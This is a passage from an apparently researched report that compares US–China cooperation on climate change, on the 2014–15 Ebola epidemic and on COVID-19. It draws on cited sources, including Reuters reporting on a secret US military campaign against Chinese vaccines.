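Three weeks before that date, Trump also announced that the United States would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty underlying the Paris Agreement. No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the formal notice to 27 February 2026 and the exit to 27 February 2027, so in December 2026 the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention.

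China had little to do with these exits. Scientific American reports that the decision to leave the convention grew out of a February 2025 order in which Trump told his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to identify treaties and organisations "contrary to the interests of the United States". It also reports that the administration sent no delegation to the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil and was seeking fossil fuel deals abroad. The old American complaint about China's inaction may have helped the case for leaving, but a climate deal with Germany or Japan would have been just as vulnerable to a change of president.

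### Beijing suspends the talks

Chinese leaders kept their climate policy but stopped discussing it with the Americans. Kerry, by then Biden's climate envoy, wanted to keep climate separate from disputes over trade, human rights and the origins of COVID-19. Beijing thought the issues belonged together, according to *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, a news report from September 2021.

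On the first of that month, while Kerry was in Tianjin for talks, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke to him by video. Wang said that the Americans described climate cooperation as an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. CGTN (2021), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, reported that he also told the United States to stop treating China as a threat and a rival. The next day Yang Jiechi, a more senior Party official, blamed poor relations on "erroneous acts" by the United States, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021). These complaints had nothing to do with emissions, and Wang was giving advance notice that China would tie climate cooperation to the rest of the relationship.

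Beijing had an argument for this linkage. American officials wanted help with one of their priorities while restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese leaders did not want to reward a policy they resented. Asia Society noted that Beijing also seriously questioned whether any American climate promise would last, given the divide between Republicans and Democrats. China therefore had less to lose from linkage after Trump's first exit from Paris, which had lowered the value of what Washington could offer.

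Two months after Wang's warning, the two countries still issued a joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow and agreed to form a working group. Cooperation broke off on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The Chinese foreign ministry responded with eight measures (CGTN 2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on illegal migrants, legal assistance, cross-border crime and drugs. The last measure on the list suspended talks on climate change.

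Nothing in either country's climate policy had prompted the suspension. Beijing seems to have chosen subjects on which Washington wanted its help, because suspending anything else would not have hurt. A government that shows how much it wants cooperation against a common danger may therefore give its rival a reason to withhold that cooperation.

China also had little to lose by suspending the talks. It went on building solar farms and electric cars for its own reasons, so it could punish Washington without making climate change much worse for itself. Parallel action protected the emissions cuts from the quarrel, but it also made the talks easier to suspend. Beijing would have found it harder to leave a joint programme on which its own cuts depended.

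### A new agreement at Sunnylands

The two governments reached another climate agreement, the Sunnylands Statement, in November 2023, as Biden and Xi prepared to meet near San Francisco. It was named after Sunnylands, where Obama and Xi had met ten years earlier. Kerry and Xie had been negotiating it for two years, according to *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

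The two countries agreed to start the working group they had promised in Glasgow, set up a technical group on methane and other gases besides carbon dioxide, and restart a joint forum on energy efficiency. Each would also advance five large carbon-capture projects by 2030. China committed for the first time to a 2035 target covering all greenhouse gases across its economy, which Washington had been requesting. The United States acknowledged that other countries expected rich ones to provide $100 billion in climate finance.

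Much of this repeated earlier promises. Obama and Xi had already announced a joint carbon-storage project in 2014, and the forum was being restarted because it had lapsed. The commitment on China's 2035 target was new, and it shows that talks could still change what a government was willing to promise. China announced the target, a cut of 7–10% from peak emissions, in September 2025, according to HuffPost's *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds*. The American government that had asked for it had left office by then.

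CSIS saw the statement as a possible sign of a wider willingness to stabilise relations. The timing supports that reading but weakens the claim that shared threats overcome rivalry. Climate cooperation stopped when the two governments quarrelled over Taiwan and revived when their presidents wanted a calmer relationship, while the climate threat hardly changed.

China's suspension interrupted talks, which the governments could resume once relations improved. But the American reversal removed rules and subsidies that would have cut emissions, and a summit can't restore those. It also left Beijing with no one in Washington to talk to about climate. In *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions*, Li can recommend only preparing for a future channel, in case an administration more interested in climate takes office.

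### Clean technology becomes part of the rivalry

In 2014 the two governments treated clean technology as something to trade. The White House's *FACT SHEET* promised an American business mission to China on green infrastructure and a commercial agreement for a 380-megawatt solar plant there. American officials also planned to bring Chinese delegations to the United States to see its technology, and evidently expected China to be a customer.

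China has since become the main supplier of solar equipment, with about 80% of the world total by Li's figures, and of batteries and electric vehicles, with more than 70%. American politicians of both parties came to see this as dependence on a rival. Biden wanted faster emissions cuts, but in 2024 he raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%. In 2025 Congress made the main tax credits for clean electricity end sooner and restricted them further through rules on "prohibited foreign entities", a category aimed mainly at Chinese companies. Kolus and colleagues report that the tax authorities have begun to issue guidance on applying these rules.

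This conflict is harder to separate from climate policy than the one over Taiwan, because a tariff on solar panels or electric cars directly raises the cost of cutting emissions, while Pelosi's visit had no effect on them. Li expects Beijing to open any new climate talks by asking how the United States can reduce its emissions while cutting economic ties with China, since it has put up barriers against the largest supplier of the equipment it needs. The two sides would have to deal with that question even if a future American president cared about climate change and Beijing left Taiwan out of the talks.

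### Does competition cut emissions better than cooperation?

Li writes that climate action is turning from a diplomatic exercise into "an economic race", but that this is "not necessarily a bad thing". A country that wants to dominate an industry will build factories without waiting for a treaty, and it has no reason to close them when a rival withdraws from one.

Good evidence supports this argument. Chinese factories can make more clean-energy equipment than the market needs, and DNV, an energy advisory firm, finds that the resulting low prices are spreading clean energy around the world. As trade tensions rise, Chinese companies are sending more of their exports to emerging markets. The Global Carbon Project estimates that China accounts for half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles. It is hard to credit the 2014 announcement, or any later joint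 statement, with an effect that large.

But a race helps the climate less when the country that is behind shuts out the leader's products. Plug-in cars made up nearly 10% of American sales in 2025, compared with 67% in China in September 2026. Kolus and colleagues project that zero-emission vehicles will reach only 19–43% of American sales by 2040. Tariffs are one of several reasons for the low American share. The United States also ended its tax credits for buyers.

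Rivalry can also make a government hold on to fossil fuels. The Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, which Patel quotes, says that geopolitical tension has increased worries about energy security at all levels of the Chinese government, and that this makes cuts in coal less certain. China has its own coal, so fear of depending on imported fuel is a reason to keep coal-fired power as well as to replace oil with electric cars.

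The race has not yet been fast enough either. The Global Carbon Project expects the world's fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because of the war with Iran, but total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate the world would use up its remaining allowance for 1.5°C of warming in less than four years. Li himself thinks progress will stay slower than it could be until the United States and Europe each have a working climate relationship with China.

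Competition also helps most with technologies that companies can sell at a profit. It has transformed solar panels, batteries and cars, and has clearly achieved more in those industries than US–China diplomacy. Companies have much less to gain from storing carbon dioxide underground or controlling many sources of methane. CSIS lists both as difficult tasks where joint work could still help, and for both the Sunnylands statement offered mainly working groups and plans for projects.

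## What did the United States and China do together against Ebola in 2014–15?

During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, American and Chinese scientists worked in the same laboratory, whereas climate cooperation mostly produced national plans and working groups. The epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, reached Liberia and Sierra Leone, and grew far larger than any earlier Ebola outbreak. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died from it. In past outbreaks it had killed 25% to 90% of those infected.

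### Health ties after SARS

The US and Chinese disease-control agencies (the US CDC and China CDC) already knew each other well. According to *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration*, American and Chinese specialists first discussed monitoring influenza in China in 1978 and signed agreements in 1989. The ties grew closer after SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that broke out in China in 2002 and that the Chinese government at first mishandled. *Global Disease Detection* (Rao, Goryoka and colleagues, 2017) describes how the US CDC then set up a programme to find new diseases close to their source. It opened a centre in China in 2006, where Chinese laboratory staff worked beside Americans to improve testing across the country. Jennifer Bouey, a health policy researcher who trained in China, told the U.S. Congress in 2020 that the United States had helped China build its public health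 system.

Twenty-four of the Chinese experts sent to Africa had graduated from a field epidemiology programme that the US CDC had supported for 15 years, according to Aboaf's study for the Carter Center, *U.S.-China Collaboration in Combating the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*.

Chan, Chen and Xu (2010) argue in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* that SARS also forced Beijing to stop treating public health as a purely domestic matter. They saw signs that China was already using health aid to strengthen its ties with Africa. So by 2014 China had trained people to send and a diplomatic reason to send them.

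### From the first aid to the Security Council

China offered help early. According to the National Health Commission's *How did the Chinese medical team help Africa fight Ebola?*, Beijing first announced aid in April 2014, with supplies worth 4 million yuan for Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea-Bissau. It promised another 30 million yuan on 7 August. On 8 August, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern, its formal alarm for an outbreak that may cross borders. On 11 August, the virologist William Liu of China CDC landed in Guinea with two colleagues to teach health workers to use Chinese protective gear. In the memoir *On the ground in Western Africa* (2016), Liu writes that China had never before sent public health specialists outside Asia to help control a disease.

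The US CDC activated its emergency operations centre in July, but the White House was slower to commit. Jimmy Kolker, then a senior official at the US health department, recalls in Kralev's *Health Diplomacy Lessons from the Last Ebola Outbreak* that the White House first asked which American interests were at stake and "Is this our problem?" The immediate risk to Americans was almost nil. Officials changed their minds when experts projected that the virus would spread beyond any capacity to treat it and would eventually cross the Atlantic.

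Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, then went to Beijing and asked China for money, staff and expertise. Aboaf dates the trip to August, while another participant's account suggests September. On 12 September China announced 200 million yuan more, and four days later it sent a laboratory team of 59 people to Sierra Leone. On 18 September both governments backed UN Security Council Resolution 2177, which called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security. Aboaf suggests that China turned to the UN because it distrusted a partnership with the United States alone, or because it did not want others to accuse the two powers of running the world together.

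Obama also announced in September that he would send about 3,000 troops, mainly to Liberia, to build treatment units and move supplies. Xi announced the largest round of Chinese aid, 500 million yuan, on 24 October. On 12 November, the day of their climate announcement, the two presidents promised in Beijing to combine their strengths against the epidemic.

### The curve in the ambassador's office

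Gayle Smith, who led the global health and humanitarian response at the National Security Council, gives the fullest American account of the diplomacy in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy*, an essay for a CSIS and Brookings project on cooperation with China. She describes visiting the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai, at the embassy in Washington. For most of the meeting, each side listed what its country was doing. Smith then took out a US CDC graph that projected the number of cases if the response did not improve. The curve rose steeply, and both could see that it put hundreds of thousands of people at risk, and probably millions. She told Cui that only two countries were big enough to "sit on that curve and bend it". He said he would speak to his government.

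In November Cui asked to see Smith at her office and brought a photograph of American military personnel unloading mobile laboratories from Chinese planes. He had framed a copy for himself. "We are bending the curve together," he told her. Smith may have misremembered the cargo, because Aboaf describes American and Chinese personnel unloading emergency supplies in Liberia, while the Chinese timetable lists the mobile laboratory's flight as going to Sierra Leone.

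By Smith's account, the visit came after the Security Council vote, by which time China had already sent its first laboratory team, so the graph of a common danger could not have prompted that deployment. Her appeal could have affected the 500 million yuan that Xi announced in October, but Beijing was also under public pressure by then. Huang (2017), in *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*, notes that Obama had complained about China's small contribution and that a UN agency had criticised Chinese billionaires. Huang thinks this criticism helps explain why China expanded its aid so quickly.

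### The projection and the final toll

By January 2016 health authorities had counted 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths, according to *Surveillance Training for Ebola Preparedness in Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal, and Mali*. Ron Klain, who coordinated the White House response from October 2014, told Congress in *Lessons from the West African Ebola Response* (2020) that experts had warned in September 2014 of more than a million deaths, and that the response cut the projected loss of life by as much as 98%. He gave Africans the most credit and said American action saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

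The comparison is less simple than Klain makes it. Smith's graph showed what would happen if nobody brought the number of cases down, so it was more a warning than a forecast. The gap between that curve and the final toll comes partly from everything that changed after September, including the arrival of foreign laboratories and treatment units, the work of local health workers and burial teams, and the precautions ordinary people took once they understood how the virus spread. Neither Klain nor Smith tries to separate these effects, and the graph cannot show how much US–China cooperation helped.

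In Sierra Leone, China's mobile laboratory arrived when the need was great. *Rapid deployment of a mobile biosafety level-3 laboratory in Sierra Leone* reports that the team tested 1,635 suspected patients between 28 September and 11 November and found Ebola in 824 of them. The laboratory could give a result within four hours of receiving a sample, so doctors knew whom to isolate. In Liberia, China opened its 100-bed treatment unit only on 25 November. By January the unit had admitted 61 people, five of whom had Ebola. These admission figures come from a presentation by the political scientist Jean-Pierre Cabestan in *China and Africa's Soft Security*, which draws on fieldwork in the three countries in 2019.

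### Money and people

The United States contributed far more than China on every measure, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts.

| Contribution | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2014, as recorded by the UN (Huang) | $1,763 million | $47 million |
| Each government's own total | $5.4 billion, including preparedness at home (Klain) | 750 million yuan, about $123 million (Huang) |
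| People sent | Over 10,000, including contractors and volunteers (Klain) | About 1,200 (Huang) |
| Military personnel among them | Up to 2,800 (Cabestan) | 524 medical staff (Cabestan) |
| Treatment units | 15, with 1,700 beds (Huang) | 1, with 100 beds (Huang) |

China's total for its own aid is more than twice the UN's figure, for two reasons. The UN left out the cost of Chinese staff and some of the ambulances, protective gear and other goods that made up much of the aid. China's total also includes money it had promised but not yet spent. Aboaf finds that by 29 December 2014 China had paid out only a very small share of its pledge. The four rounds in the official timetable add up to 734 million yuan, close to the 750 million that Chinese officials usually cite. American funding in 2014 was about 14 times China's by the Chinese total and about 38 times by the UN's.

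Huang argues that China looks more generous after adjusting for its lower income. He divides each country's aid by its GDP per person, which puts China close to Britain and ahead of the other rich donors except the United States. This method favours countries with large populations, because it is equivalent to multiplying aid as a share of GDP by population. By this measure India, which gave $11 million, outranks Germany, which gave $167 million. China was still a middle-income country in 2014, but this calculation does not show that it paid a fair share.

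The personnel figures are also not directly comparable, because Klain's 10,000 includes charity staff, while the Chinese figure covers mainly government medical teams. The US CDC alone is a closer comparison. It sent more than 1,200 people, according to *Ebola in West Africa* (2015), about as many as the whole Chinese mission. The table also leaves out a hospital near Freetown, Sierra Leone's capital, where a Chinese military team treated 285 confirmed Ebola patients, just over half of whom survived.

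China deserves more credit for its timing. It sent aid in April and August, before most rich countries had given much, and its experts arrived in August as American, European and Japanese aid groups were pulling people out.

### How much of the work was joint?

The closest cooperation was in the laboratory. In early 2015, China replaced its mobile unit with a permanent high-security laboratory at Jui, near Freetown. Rice (2020), in *Six Crises*, recalls US and Chinese team members working together at a Chinese laboratory in Sierra Leone. According to a US CDC photo caption (2015), two Chinese scientists took the CDC's Ebola test to Jui, along with supplies and training, and their language skills helped them do this quickly. Rao and colleagues, who worked for the US CDC, say that China had the resources and the will to respond but less experience of Ebola. They also say that years of shared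 laboratory work made the new partnership possible.

The Jui laboratory also worked with the US CDC, the WHO and Sierra Leone's health ministry on a joint study of how long the virus persists in survivors. Doctors needed the answer to advise survivors on whether they could still infect others.

But the two countries did most of their work separately. The US CDC ran its own laboratory in Bo, Sierra Leone, which processed more than 20,000 samples, according to CDC's *Ebola Report*. The Chinese teams had tested nearly 9,000 by December 2015. Aboaf finds that each country built treatment centres on its own timetable, with little joint planning, and probably duplicated some of the other's work.

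Smith herself says the two militaries did not coordinate in practice on the ground, though both attended the same planning meetings. Huang likewise finds no sign that Chinese military doctors worked closely with American or British ones. But he reports that the US Air Force lent large forklifts to unload Chinese supplies in Liberia, and that Chinese soldiers trained Liberian engineers who then helped the US Army build its treatment centre.

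Cabestan is the most sceptical. He says that Britain led the foreign effort in Sierra Leone, France in Guinea and the United States in Liberia, and that China did not play a leading role, though its media claimed it did. He attributes the impression that it did to "good PR work". In Guinea, China did not attend the donors' coordination meetings, and in Liberia it coordinated with the Americans only to a limited extent, in meetings about logistics. He accuses Huang of overestimating China's role, but they disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Cabestan also calls China a substantial contributor of people and goods, and Huang also reports that its share of the funding was small. Cabestan's remarks on duplicated work repeat Aboaf's, but his findings about the coordination meetings are independent evidence and agree with Smith's account.

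The United States and China therefore acted mainly in parallel, with a small amount of joint work in the laboratories. Neither country gave up an advantage over the other, and China's army learned how to send medical units far from home at short notice.

The closest the two countries came to a conflict was over a medicine. An American company, Mapp Biopharmaceutical, had developed an experimental treatment called ZMapp, but grew it in tobacco cells and soon ran out. The Chinese company Mabworks used information in ZMapp's patent to develop a version that could be made faster, in mammalian cells, and produced about 100 doses within three months. Doctors gave it to a British military nurse, who recovered. Some American officials complained that the Chinese version infringed patents held by the US and Canadian governments, while Mabworks said it had a licence. In 2015 the companies agreed that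 Mapp could market the Chinese version everywhere except China.

### Why Beijing took part

About 20,000 Chinese citizens lived in the affected countries in the summer of 2014, and Chinese companies had $15 billion of work under way in West Africa. China accounted for 47% of Sierra Leone's trade. Beijing did not organise an evacuation, partly to distinguish itself from Western countries, but nearly half of the Chinese citizens in the region left anyway. The Chinese ambassador to Liberia asked companies to keep their workers on site.

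The danger inside China was much smaller. China had no direct flights to the three countries, and a study by Chinese scientists predicted between 6 and 194 imported cases. By November officials had screened more than 26,000 arrivals and found no cases. Huang visited China three times that autumn and winter and noticed no panic. The government worried more about embarrassment at events it was hosting, including the Youth Olympics in August and the APEC summit in November. A state newspaper warned that a single case during the Youth Olympics would overshadow the games.

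Huang's own evidence does not support his inference, from the use of elite army units, that Beijing saw Ebola as an existential threat. An army with orders to take on more relief work abroad may go for the experience and the prestige. Ebola was a catastrophe for West Africa but a serious, distant risk for the United States and China, so it only partly tests whether rivals cooperate when they fear for their own survival.

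SARS had made Chinese officials take distant outbreaks seriously. Smith thinks that even China's top leaders understood how a virus spreads and were therefore open to working with Americans. The health minister, Li Bin, said that by helping West Africa, China was "also helping itself". These motives fit the shared-threat claim better than Beijing's motives for the climate deal, because helping to contain Ebola abroad protected China only if the whole international effort succeeded.

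China also had its reputation to consider, and the aid could earn it credit in both Africa and Washington. Critics accused China of caring only about Africa's minerals, and a scholar at a government think tank described health aid as China's most effective way of winning influence there. Aboaf adds that China wanted to promote Xi's new model of great power relations and make Obama's visit a success, motives that also lay behind the climate announcement.

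Smith says Obama's instruction to involve China came from his Ebola policy, not his China policy. Her main advice for later crises is therefore to keep work on the virus separate from the wider relationship. She also recommends treating the virus as the adversary, arguing from data, and abandoning prepared talking points when an emergency calls for frankness. These are sensible rules for officials whose governments both want to cooperate. But the separation held in 2014 without a serious test, because nothing forced Beijing to choose between the Ebola work and a quarrel like the later one over Taiwan.

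### What followed

The two governments tried to make their cooperation last. In June 2015 they signed a memorandum on new infectious diseases at a joint symposium on Ebola. That September the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and China's commerce ministry agreed to coordinate their aid to Africa, meet every year and keep in touch through named offices.

The agreements made little difference when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. Both countries sent money and experts, but Aboaf, writing in 2019, found no evidence that they worked together, even though WHO had again declared an international emergency in July 2019. Smith says US–China cooperation had already declined before the outbreak began. The Trump administration has since dismantled USAID, the American party to the 2015 aid agreement.

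Support for the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) lasted longer. Before the epidemic, the African Union had no continent-wide disease-control agency. It signed an agreement with the United States in April 2015 to create one, and a similar agreement with China in June 2016. Experts from the US CDC and China CDC then advised the new agency on surveillance and training. Africa CDC opened in 2017, and *Politics of disease control in Africa* lists both countries among the agency's funders. Because it belonged to the African Union's member states, it could keep working when the United States and China let their own health ties lapse, and Smith credits it with a vital role in Africa during COVID-19.

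## Why did cooperation collapse during COVID-19?

The ties that had brought American and Chinese scientists together in Sierra Leone were much weaker by the end of 2019, when a new coronavirus began to spread in Wuhan, China. COVID-19 threatened both countries far more directly than Ebola had. It killed an estimated 20 million people worldwide, according to a WHO figure reported by TerraDaily. Yet the two governments cooperated less against it than they had against Ebola in West Africa, and the American military secretly campaigned against Chinese vaccines.

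### Health ties before the virus

In *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, the political scientist Deborah Seligsohn traces the decline in cooperation to the last years of the Obama administration. American officials working on the Africa CDC project grew suspicious of China's requests for biological samples, and some came to believe that China wanted DNA to track individuals. Seligsohn found no public evidence for this. *The Rise and Fall of the US-China Health Relationship* (2021) also says the American presence began to change under Obama, as China's own expertise grew, but dates the dramatic shift to Trump's first term.

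By 2018 Washington was showing little interest in the work of American health staff in China. The general agreement on scientific cooperation lapsed for 18 months, and the two governments renewed it only shortly before the outbreak. Several agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also lapsed. China made joint work harder too by requiring, from April 2018, that research data pass through government data centres before foreign scientists could use them. American officials were increasingly looking for Chinese scientists who might be stealing intellectual property. Elanah Uretsky, a scholar of global health, says in BrandeisNOW's *How could better US-China relations help fight pandemics?* that this suspicion probably damaged cooperation further.

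The US CDC also cut its staff in Beijing, though published figures for the cut differ. Greenberg (2020) obtained a breakdown from the agency for *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*. Reuters reporters compared old versions of the CDC's website for *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*, published in The Business Standard. An expert in ChinaFile's March 2020 discussion, *Is U.S.-China Cooperation on COVID-19 Still Possible?*, gave rougher numbers without dates.

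| Source | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 47 in March 2019 (8 Americans, 39 Chinese) | 14 in December 2019 (3 Americans, 11 Chinese) |
| The Business Standard | About 47 in January 2017 (8 Americans, about 40 Chinese) | About 14 in March 2020 (3 Americans, about 10 Chinese) |
| ChinaFile | 10–12 Americans, 40 Chinese | 1 or 2 Americans, a handful of Chinese |

Greenberg and Reuters agree on the size of the cut. Their dates are compatible if the office stayed the same size for two years and then shrank within nine months, or if the agency was slow to update its website. In May 2020, Joe Biden claimed that Trump had cut the staff from 44 to four, but he mixed up two counts. The 44 was close to the whole staff, including Chinese employees, while the four was close to the number of Americans left.

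The totals are a poor guide to what the United States lost, because a third of the lost posts belonged to an HIV/AIDS programme. The programme for detecting new outbreaks lost all four of its American staff and five of its ten Chinese staff. Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who trained outbreak investigators inside China CDC, left in July 2019 after learning that her post would be cut, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China’s Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*. The US CDC later said it had ended the post because of China's "excellent technical capability".

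Some of this was ordinary neglect. After the Ebola epidemic, Congress gave the US CDC about $600 million to detect diseases abroad, and that money ran out in 2019. The agency had told staff in January 2018 that the programme would shrink to ten countries, excluding China. But hostility to China also played a part. A US official told Reuters that the White House had spent two years pressing agencies to stop funding programmes in China. When the American ambassador objected, according to the same source, an administration official told him to "get with the program". USAID closed its Beijing office in 2019, partly because Chinese officials had become harder to reach. The National Science Foundation also closed its Beijing office, but it was closing all its foreign offices.

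### What China told the world in January 2020

The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) gives a chronology of the outbreak's first weeks. Hospitals in Wuhan identified cases of an unexplained pneumonia in late December 2019. WHO headquarters learned of them on 31 December from a machine translation of a Chinese media report and asked Beijing for confirmation. On 3 January, Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, told his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, about the outbreak. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had discussed the cases with colleagues online.

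Chinese scientists sequenced the virus quickly, but their government delayed publication. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, found that a team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the full genome by 2 January and three more laboratories had it by 5 January. The National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, had forbidden laboratories to publish without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, who led a laboratory in Shanghai, posted the genome anyway on 11 January, and government laboratories posted theirs the next day. The AP blames competition within the Chinese health system and tight control of information. *Toxic*, a later AP investigation published by ABC News, reports that officials closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus as early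 as 6 January.

On 14 January the health minister, Ma Xiaowei, held a secret teleconference at which his commission told provincial officials that a pandemic was probable, according to internal documents described by the San Mateo Daily Journal. In the six days before Xi warned the public, Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions began travelling for the Lunar New Year. More than 3,000 people had caught the virus by then, according to estimates in FOX 13 Seattle's *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*.

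Beijing also kept the WHO waiting for detailed patient data for at least two weeks after the genome came out. WHO officials complained about this in private while the organization publicly praised China's openness. Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, said in a recorded meeting that the Chinese were giving the agency information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster.

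After 20 January China acted forcefully. It closed off Wuhan and then the surrounding province of Hubei, and sent in some 9,000 epidemiologists to trace infections. Seligsohn points out that China responded much faster than it had to SARS, when local officials hid the disease for months and Beijing did not announce its own outbreak until April 2003. But the new virus also spread faster, so the shorter delay may have done more harm.

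### The American offer and the WHO mission

On 6 January Redfield and the US health secretary, Alex Azar, offered to send American experts to China. Beijing did not take up the offer, and the Trump administration later accused it of keeping them out. Seligsohn thinks the offer was badly judged because it included help with mapping the genome, which Chinese laboratories had already done. On this reading, Redfield's agency had either underestimated the laboratories or clumsily tried to get a sample of the virus.

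China was more willing to admit Americans who came with the WHO. During SARS, about 40 US CDC staff joined the WHO's Beijing office and entered the country on UN documents, which made it easier for the Chinese government to accept their help. In 2020, a WHO mission that included an American expert visited China from 16 to 24 February. By then China had reported more than 75,000 cases, according to Reuters reporter Marisa Taylor.

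Seligsohn finds little evidence that the United States used what the mission learned. China had isolated patients before they showed symptoms and had set up separate fever hospitals. The US CDC also chose not to use a test that the WHO had developed. It had sent thousands of staff to West Africa during Ebola, but organised no similar effort for New York when the city's outbreak began. China delayed sharing information in January, but by late February Washington had useful information from China and did little with it.

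### From accusations to the break with the WHO

On 31 January Trump suspended entry for most foreigners who had been in mainland China during the previous 14 days. The ban was unilateral, but it came a day after the WHO declared an international emergency, and a government can close its borders to slow a disease even when it has no dispute with another country.

The quarrel became public on 25 February, when Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, accused China of mishandling the epidemic through "censorship". On the same day, the US CDC first told Americans to prepare for an outbreak at home. In March, Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American at a military sports competition had brought the virus to Wuhan, or that it came from Fort Detrick, a US Army laboratory in Maryland. Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024),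 a Reuters investigation, cites a US Justice Department complaint alleging that Chinese intelligence operatives spread the Fort Detrick story through fake accounts. Trump began to use the term "China virus" and said he was responding to the accusation against American soldiers. Beijing then announced that it would expel American journalists working for three newspapers.

Experts on both sides tried to stop the collapse. On 28 and 29 March 2020, 11 Chinese and 18 American specialists met online. *No choice but to cooperate* (2020), published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, summarises their discussion. Li Bin, a professor of international relations, argued that in a trade war one side's gain may be the other's loss, but in a pandemic "your loss is also my loss". Yao Yunzhu, an adviser to the China Association of Military Sciences, warned that many Chinese people thought the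 United States was throwing rocks at a country trapped in a well.

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 26 March. Trump wrote afterwards, "We are working closely together. Much respect!" Xinhua reported that he had promised to make a personal effort to keep cooperation on track. One expert in ChinaFile doubted that the cooperation would last, because many officials below Trump thought that working with Beijing gave legitimacy to a leadership that did not deserve it. Chinese officials seemed committed to conspiracy theories about the virus and to using the pandemic to show the superiority of their political system.

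The truce lasted less than three weeks. In mid-April Trump froze American payments to the WHO, and on 29 May he announced that the United States was leaving the organisation, accusing it of helping China hide the epidemic. The AP's recordings count against this charge, because they show that Beijing had kept the WHO itself poorly informed. Washington gave the required year's notice in July. Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect, but Trump completed it in his second term. The dispute damaged the organisation through which China had found it easiest to accept American experts.

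### Research, supplies and vaccines

The United States began leaving China out of medical research soon after the call between the presidents. In April 2020 the NIH set up a partnership with 18 drug companies, none of them Chinese, to plan research on treatments and vaccines. Yet Chinese companies were developing nine of the 19 vaccines then in clinical trials, according to the South China Morning Post's *US increasingly excludes China from coronavirus research projects*. General Gustave Perna, who co-led Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, told senators he would work with countries friendly to US national security. When a senator asked whether that included China, he said, "Right now, for me, it does not."

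The NIH also cancelled a grant for EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation, to study bat coronaviruses with Chinese research institutions. The study had already supplied two genetic sequences that scientists used to test remdesivir, an antiviral drug. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, said the White House had guided the decision, while the health department said the grantee had broken NIH rules. The cancellation deprived the United States of a source of knowledge about coronaviruses during a pandemic.

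Some exchange continued, but it was mostly trade, which does not require a joint plan. The United States still needed medical equipment from Chinese factories, and Charlene Barshefsky, a former US trade representative who took part in the Tsinghua discussion, urged both governments to lift tariffs and export bans on it. The most valuable scientific exchange was the genome Zhang had posted, because laboratories abroad could use it to develop tests and vaccines without any agreement with Beijing.

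China used its supplies to gain influence. It sent masks and ventilators abroad, and in May 2020 Xi promised to make a Chinese vaccine a "global public good". In a speech that July, the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, said he had asked Xi for early access to the vaccine and that his country would no longer challenge Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. China's foreign minister granted the request days later. The United States put its own population first and, as the health law scholar Lawrence Gostin told Reuters, took most of the supply off the world market.

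Interaksyon reports that in spring 2020 the American military began a secret campaign to discredit Chinese aid, using at least 300 fake accounts posing as Filipinos. The posts attacked Chinese masks and test kits, and later the vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac. In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts claimed that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which could make Muslims refuse them. A senior officer involved told Reuters that the military had not considered public health: "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign.

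The Biden White House ordered the military to stop in spring 2021. In a document sent to the Philippine government in June 2024, the US admitted that its military had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness, conceded "missteps" and said the messages about COVID-19 had ended in August 2021, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). A Pentagon spokesman declined to confirm the document. He acknowledged that the department had distributed social media content about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, but said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts about the Philippines that Reuters cited. He would not say whether contractors had run the accounts.

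Nobody knows how many deaths the campaign caused, and Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but Filipinos already had other reasons to be wary, including a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 and anger at China over disputed waters.

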